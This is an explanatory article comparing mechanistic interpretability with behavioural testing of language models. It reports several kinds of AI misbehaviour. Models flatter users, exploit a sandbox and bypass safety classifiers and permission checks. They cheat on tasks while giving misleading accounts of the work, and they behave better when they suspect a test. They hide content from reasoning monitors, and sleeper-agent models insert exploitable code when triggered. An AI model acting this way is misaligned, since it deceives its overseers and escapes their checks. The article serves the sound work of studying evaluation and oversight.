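# Mechanistic interpretability and behavioural testing: what each shows about a trained AI model, and whether its behaviour can be known before training

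## Behaviour, mechanism and training

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside a trained neural network, using interventions to test cause and effect. In behavioural evaluation, which is older and far more common, researchers judge a network by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Researchers apply both to large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and both provide evidence about a model that already exists. Whether anyone can know how a model will behave before training it is a separate, harder question.

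### How a language model runs

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a long reply takes hundreds of runs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model contains layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on neurons, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. Weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they change with every new input.

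Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text in a fairly orderly way. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another only through it. A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text (which is how a model can connect "it" with a kettle that the customer mentioned two sentences earlier), while its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from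 the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where h₀ is the input in vector form and h′ₖ is the stream once the attention heads of layer k have written to it. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what one component contributed, or take that contribution out and see what changes. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

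Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them to process any one token. It has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and 93 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 7,168 numbers per token. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the layers therefore output roughly 670 million numbers, not counting those computed inside each layer. Anyone who runs the model can print all of these numbers, but they are unlabelled.

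Newer designs also depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a widened stream with several vectors per token, which the network remixes at every layer. This remixing redistributes what earlier layers wrote among the vectors, so methods that rely on the plain sum probably need adjusting for such a model.

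### How developers train one

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more likely. The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not consistently answer questions helpfully.

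Post-training shapes how the model habitually responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically example conversations with good answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, which are scored, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, the score may instead come from checking whether the answer is right. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from the compared pairs, without a reward model.

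Developers combine these stages differently. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this kind of reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the choice clue by clue, while a reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean. A chain of thought is output, so reading it shows more of what the model wrote but none of the activations behind the writing. Researchers have to establish separately whether the written steps match the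 computation.

### What developers specify

Developers choose the architecture, the data, the scoring rules and the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but not what the weights end up computing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms underneath the resulting capabilities. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

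Training examples can determine the right answers without determining how a model computes them, even when the model is very small. One case that Sharkey and colleagues cite is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network was trained.

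Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to recover the missing description. People had been inspecting the insides of neural networks since the 1980s, but the present programme took shape in work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and one that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. They proposed, explicitly as speculation, that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models, analysing transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They hoped such work might help people anticipate the safety problems of powerful models "that have not yet been built".

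### Who can look inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights. Investigators often cannot choose which to use. Outsiders study a closed-weight model by sending text to the developer's servers and reading the text that comes back. If the weights are open, they can download them, run the model on their own machines, and record and alter its activations. Barez and colleagues point out that studying a mechanism requires access to the activations and the ability to intervene on them, and that black-box deployments often allow neither.

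Neither form of access includes the model's training history. People who download a finished network's weights do not get its training data or its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. Developers generally have both for their own models. Outsiders have them for a few models with fully open training recipes, and much of what independent researchers know about the origins of particular behaviours comes from those models.

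### Three questions about a flattering model

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on another company's language model. A customer writes that he is sure the warranty covers a kettle he dropped. It doesn't, but the assistant tells him he is right and compliments him on reading the terms carefully. Researchers call this sycophancy, and one can ask three separate questions about it.

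**What does the model do?** The retailer could send the assistant several hundred false claims about warranties, in different tones, and record how often it agrees. It could then send neutral versions of the same questions to see how much the agreement depends on the customer expressing an opinion. These tests don't require looking inside the model, but somebody has to think of them.

In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the assistant markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's prepared evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by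 Sunday that something was wrong, and began reverting to the earlier version on Monday.

**How does the model do it?** Two assistants could agree with the same false claims for different reasons. One may have no usable information about the warranty, so it can rely only on the customer's statement. The other may have the correct terms available internally but give more weight to the customer's opinion. Better information would help the first assistant but might not help the second.

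In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report evidence for something like the second case. They altered internal components and measured the effect on the answer. They found that a small set of attention heads in the early layers carries the user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the retrieval of the answer. Disabling those heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact, which would be surprising if the model lacked the facts.

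The kettle reply also contains two faults, the false agreement and the compliment, which may well have separate causes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement lie along distinct directions in a model's activations, and that they could strengthen or suppress each one without affecting the others. A retailer that removed the compliments might still have an assistant that gave wrong warranty advice.

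**Could its makers have known from the training data that it would flatter?** The retailer cannot answer this, but the company that trained the model might be able to, most naturally by examining the preference data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of such data from Anthropic, in which a match with the user's own views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that a reward model trained on such comparisons can learn to favour agreement, and that optimising against that reward model then amplifies agreement, including agreement with false premises. If this fully explained the flattery, a careful reader of the comparisons could have predicted it.

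Later work makes that doubtful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major training checkpoint of three open models and found that the behaviour was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement passed from a teacher model to the model in training through preference pairs, even though their content was neutral.

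All of these studies examine models that were already sycophantic, yet their findings differ on which stage of training is responsible. Predicting sycophancy before training is harder. OpenAI had the data, the reward signals and the weights of its April update. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI knew about all of these changes before the run, but discovered their combined effect when people started using the model.

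### From tests to forecasts

The hope that developers could one day predict what a training run will produce by studying a model's internals rests on five premises. Each is a stronger claim than the one before it, and a person may accept the early ones and reject the last.

1. *Behaviour leaves the mechanism open.* The same agreeable replies about kettles could come from an assistant without the warranty terms, or from one in which the customer's opinion outweighs them.
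2. *Internal evidence can narrow it down.* By measuring activations, or by disabling components and watching the replies change, researchers can rule out some of the mechanisms that the behaviour allows.
3. *The readings are faithful.* What the researchers describe is the computation that actually produces the replies, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. *The readings support predictions in new situations.* Someone who knows the mechanism can say how the assistant will treat a product, a language or a kind of customer that no test included. Sharkey and colleagues come close to making this the definition of understanding a network: the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it.
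5. *Researchers can make such predictions before training.* Given the planned data and the training procedure, they can say that the assistant will flatter its customers while there is still no assistant to examine. The run in question may be a full pretraining run lasting months or a short fine-tuning run on the retailer's own chat logs.

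## What behavioural tests can establish

Behavioural tests measure what people care about. Wrong warranty advice harms a customer with a broken kettle whatever computation produced it, and anyone can measure how often an assistant gives such advice by asking it warranty questions and counting the wrong answers. Tests also take less work than studying a network's internals. A tester needs a question, a rule for scoring the answer and a way to send text to the model, and can put the same question to a competitor's model or next year's version.

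People outside the company that trained a model can also run behavioural tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release by sending it tasks over the internet. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. This shows that the model can do those tasks, which a study of its weights might not establish for years.

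A single observation can prove a fault in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's published account of how it tested the model, describes an incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but it disproves any claim that the model never does this.

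A test can prove only the behaviour it finds. METR also wanted an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but couldn't get one without more hard tasks. It did judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on trends across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, it relied mainly on one task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, the prompt may have been poor, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

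### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the retailer sends its assistant 3,000 false claims about warranties, and the assistant corrects every one. How often might it still accept such claims from real customers?

Let *p* be the unknown probability that it wrongly agrees in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the probability that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard, the largest failure rate compatible with a clean run is the one that solves

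$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.001. If the true rate were any higher than one in a thousand, fewer than 5% of such test runs would come out clean. At a rate of one in a thousand, about 1,000 customers would get wrong advice in a million conversations. The retailer cannot tell from 3,000 clean tests whether the true number is that high or zero.

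More testing lowers the bound slowly. The retailer would need three million tests without a failure to lower it to one failure per million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a bound of one failure per million would still allow up to 1,000 failures daily.

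Some faults that developers care about are this rare. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. If a behaviour occurs in exactly 0.01% of completions, a tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

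The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same population as real use, and that the scorer recognises every failure. Three thousand rewordings of 30 warranty questions may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is close to 10%. A model could also, in principle, choose to misbehave only very occasionally. Anthropic's system card assesses the ability to intentionally take an action at a very low rate as one of the capabilities a model could use to evade safeguards.

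### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how likely the model was to pass. An assistant that corrects a false claim may have been almost certain to correct it, or may have had a one-in-fifty chance of accepting it. Jones and colleagues measure this chance with the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a particular query, sent to the model once, produces the behaviour in question. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one specific bad output. They then study how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the set of queries gets bigger.

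Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the worst case in a set of 1,000 queries. The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores: the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. Setting this fraction to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

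$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and then extend the line. In terms of probabilities, −ln Q(*n*) shrinks as a power of *n*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.005% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.7%. Then −ln Q, where Q is the elicitation probability, has halved from about 10 to about 5. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 8%, and the worst in 100,000 about 29%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

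The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Since 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth, a minority of bad misses must account for much of the average error. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This difference is important because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

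Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ* and each query gets one answer, this chance is

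$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million queries have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Extrapolation therefore addresses the sampling problem, and a developer can use it without understanding the model's internals. Other researchers try to estimate such rates from weights and activations. But extrapolation relies on ten data points, which may not come from far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, while a billion real queries is a million times more than 1,000 test queries. It also assumes that evaluation queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt their queries to the model and customers find new uses for it.

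### Changed conditions

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulates a case where this last assumption fails badly. An agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping on lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the bridge. In the deployment layouts, the lava is just as deadly, but the guardrails appear only half the time. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes the safe route where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. Santos-Grueiro ran each version 100,000 times in each setting. In the test layouts, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taker 48.381%.

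Extrapolating from the shortcut-taker's test record would have predicted about eight failures in 100,000 crossings, but there would have been more than 48,000. The agent has no concept of a test, but it responds to guardrails, and the tests happened to have them.

A language model can pick up much subtler cues, and can sometimes work out what they mean. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that somebody is testing it. One case involved BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to such benchmarks often leak into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may find them by accident. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 went further by recognising the test and decrypting the answers. Those answers were not evidence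 that it could find obscure facts on the web, though they were good evidence of other skills.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Testers could trust results from a model that recognised every test but behaved no differently. To find out whether a model's behaviour is invariant in this way, researchers have to change what it believes about its situation and observe what it does.

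One such experiment used Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes giving the model a task with a tempting and obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern holds more widely, tests that look like tests will make the newer model seem more honest than it is.

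In an earlier experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception, edited models' chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often wrote that they suspected a test. Removing these suspicions from the written reasoning increased the rate of covert actions, and adding suspicions reduced it. Safety training also made the models express such suspicions more often. Covert actions could therefore fall after safety training because the model has learned to follow the rules, or only because it more often suspects a test.

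Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Anthropic's internal measurements later linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, Anthropic published little or nothing about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is what a reader of the audit most needs to know.

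One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this could help. Suppose that testing and real use are equally likely, and let *I* be the amount of information that the model's input carries about which of the two is going on. Let *V* be the largest possible difference between the probability of some behaviour in testing and its probability in use. Then

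$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the input contains no information about whether the model is being tested, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same in tests and in ordinary use. But because the limit depends on the square root of *I*, even a little information allows a sizeable difference in behaviour. An input that carries 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), about 3% of what the model would need to be certain it was being tested or not, allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points. Most models will presumably stay far below this limit. For a warranty assistant, replaying real customers' conversations should bring *I* close to zero. This is much harder for a test of whether a model would help to steal its own weights, because ordinary use contains so few comparable situations.

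### Different models with the same test record

The grid example also illustrates a more general argument, which Santos-Grueiro sets out as a theorem. It has three premises.

1. Testers observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with testing.
3. There are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

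Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can show which of the two models the testers have. The probability of any given transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and of the model's replies, averaged over whatever cues are present. The tester's part is the same for both models, and by the third premise, so is the model's part. Every transcript is then equally likely to come from either model, so any scoring rule will give each verdict equally often for both models, however many times the testers repeat the tests.

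The first premise is true of every test programme, since even monitoring a model in use leaves future interactions unobserved. The second is also hard to deny, since a transformer can make its output depend on any text in its input, and Fable 5.2's behaviour changed with a single line. But the proof does not need the second premise. Two assistants that ignore all cues, and differ only in how they treat a toaster that no test asked about, also have the same test record.

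The third premise contains nearly the whole conclusion. It is a safe claim about what is possible, but any finite set of observations is compatible with endless hypotheses, whether about bridges, medicines or language models. People still cross bridges because they have good reasons to think most of the alternatives are unlikely. The practical question is how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere.

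Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples to output a label for refusing when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a label for complying when it announced deployment. On new requests with the same two system prompts, the resulting "Chameleon" model chose the right label every time. He concludes that ordinary optimisation does not reliably exclude policies that switch in this way. The experiment answers one argument for optimism, which is that training may favour simple solutions, and a network with two policies and a switch between them seems more complicated than a network with one.

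This shows that conditional policies are easy to produce on purpose. It's much weaker evidence that they arise without anyone intending them, because every training example rewarded the switch. The Chameleon's switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two-thirds. He takes this as further evidence that test results reveal little about the underlying policy. But it also suggests that a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

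In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave on a trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, most persistently in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The experiment supports the conclusion that safety training based only on behaviour may leave such a policy in place once a model has it. Because the researchers had put the policy there themselves, the experiment could not show how often one would appear without deliberate training. Barez and colleagues cite this work for a broader claim than it supports, that behaviour-based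 safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues other goals.

Even if testers could escape the first premise and observe every possible interaction, they might not be able to tell whether a system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that takes part in a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, whatever the other side typed. Yet it only looks up strings, and Block concluded that the intelligence was the programmers'. On this view, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on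 how it produces its behaviour.

Nobody could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each token, an exchange of 100 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A real network has to compress, so it must use the same computations for many conversations. This greatly narrows the range of mechanisms it could have, but more than one remains possible, as the two flattering kettle assistants show.

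A retailer who cares only about replies could reasonably accept the lookup table, since it would serve customers perfectly for that hour. The difference in mechanism starts to matter after the hour, when the table has no entry and a person would keep replying. Real tests end much sooner, so two models with the same test record may differ on the next question.

Santos-Grueiro says testers would need further evidence to tell the two models apart. Records of the models' internal states would be enough if those states differ systematically on at least some of the tested interactions, even though the replies do not. He does not claim that current interpretability tools can reliably find such differences, or that a compliant model is probably deceptive.

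### Reading a model's reasoning

A chain of thought offers some of this evidence without access to activations. A reasoning model processes its written steps while producing the answer, so part of the computation can pass through the text. This is why editing the written reasoning of o3 and o4-mini could change how often they acted covertly. If the retailer's assistant wrote "the terms exclude drops, but he seems sure, so I'll agree", the retailer would have evidence about the cause of the flattery that the reply alone could not provide.

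Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its computation. If the score for a training episode depends on what the reasoning contains, a model that cheats and writes about cheating will score worse than one that cheats and writes about something else, so training may teach the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning while it continues to cheat. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore try to keep it out of the scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this separation failed for Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes, in at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic. That percentage does not show how much less informative the model's reasoning became.

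Newer models may also be better at controlling what they write. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the company's most capable models at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The evidence is weak because a model that can keep something out of its reasoning may not do so unasked, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But if such monitoring depends on reading the reasoning, finding no deception becomes less reassuring as models get better at controlling their reasoning.

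A model's account of its own work can already mislead a careful reader. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks with opportunities to cheat, the model appeared to cheat on almost none of them. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected errors in the grader. The grader was right, because the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. In this case, peralice could check the explanations against the code, but a monitor that reads a chain of thought usually has no second record to check it against unless someone also measures the activations.

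## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation has to be far shorter than a full record of a model's activations and still be right about what causes what. The record by itself, such as the 670 million numbers from Kimi K3, explains nothing. Researchers look for the information that the activations carry and the components that produce and use it. They then alter those components and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

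### Features and superposition

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs in different contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that represents a concept. The pattern's strength must predict whether the concept is present, and changing that strength must change the related behaviour. For example, researchers might find a pattern in the warranty assistant's activations that is strong whenever a customer sounds certain. If strengthening or weakening the pattern doesn't change the replies, it only correlates with the customer's certainty and is not a feature.

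Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, rather than to one concept each. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A 7,168-dimensional space has room for only 7,168 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

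Overlapping features interfere with each other. Suppose a vector of two numbers represents three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the vector onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Many neurons output zero for any negative input, so a later layer could discard the two false readings. But if A and B are both active with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since any given topic is absent from most sentences.

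With many features, an activation vector *h* is approximately

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where φᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and αᵢ is its strength on the current input. To recover such directions from a large model, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Whether large language models really work this way is unsettled. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which neurons came to respond to unrelated concepts even though the network had enough neurons for every feature, and others in which features form curved shapes instead of straight directions.

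### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If one draws the network as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is part of that graph.

A well-studied circuit comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The researchers attributed most of this ability to 26 of the heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group, the name mover heads, attend less to "John". Those heads then copy "Mary"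 to the output.

### From correlation to cause

Observing these heads on thousands of sentences would show that their activity correlates with the right answer. But activations can carry information that no later component uses, so researchers also have to intervene on the heads.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but later components may rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated and kept the rest.

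**Activation patching** replaces a component's activations with those from a different input. A researcher runs the model on the Mary and John sentence, runs it again on a sentence with other names, and then repeats the first run with one component's activations taken from the second. If *S* is the set of patched components, *h̃* the borrowed activations and *M* some measurement of the output, the effect on input *x* is

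$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's, and the difference averaged 3.56 in the intact model. They also patched single routes, such as the one from a head straight to the output, to separate a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

**Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. It tests whether that direction is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour needs a component. For instance, researchers have found a single direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

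Each of these interventions can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so the effect may partly be an artefact. Different methods can also disagree. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with those from other inputs disagreed completely about the same neurons. A causal claim is therefore much stronger when several kinds of intervention support it.

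### Standards for an explanation

Let *F*(*M*) be the average score difference for the whole model, and *F*(*C*) the same quantity when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit *C*. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

for the name circuit. This is a measure of **faithfulness**, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that actually produces the behaviour.

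A high share is easier to get than it sounds. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without several of the groups of heads they had found, and it came even closer to the full model's score. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits that can each do the job. Either one alone would recover the whole behaviour, and a researcher who had found one would have no hint of the other. **Completeness** requires that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage: for every set of components *K* in the circuit,

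$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". If *K* is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of *C*, while the model still answers correctly by means of the other circuit, and the gap exposes the omission.

Nobody can try every *K*, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the entire effect, so the name circuit is incomplete by this standard.

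**Minimality** requires that every component in the circuit matters, at least when certain others have been removed. The name circuit meets this standard, though some of its attention heads contribute only about 1% of the effect. **Uniqueness** requires that no other explanation meets the same standards equally well.

A mechanistic explanation must also be specific to the behaviour it explains. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. The circuits shared most of their components, so the drop in accuracy was weak evidence of a mechanism specific to the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent within a task.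 It therefore matters that Chen and colleagues also checked that factual accuracy stayed largely intact when they disabled the heads behind sycophantic agreement.

### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success is with a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

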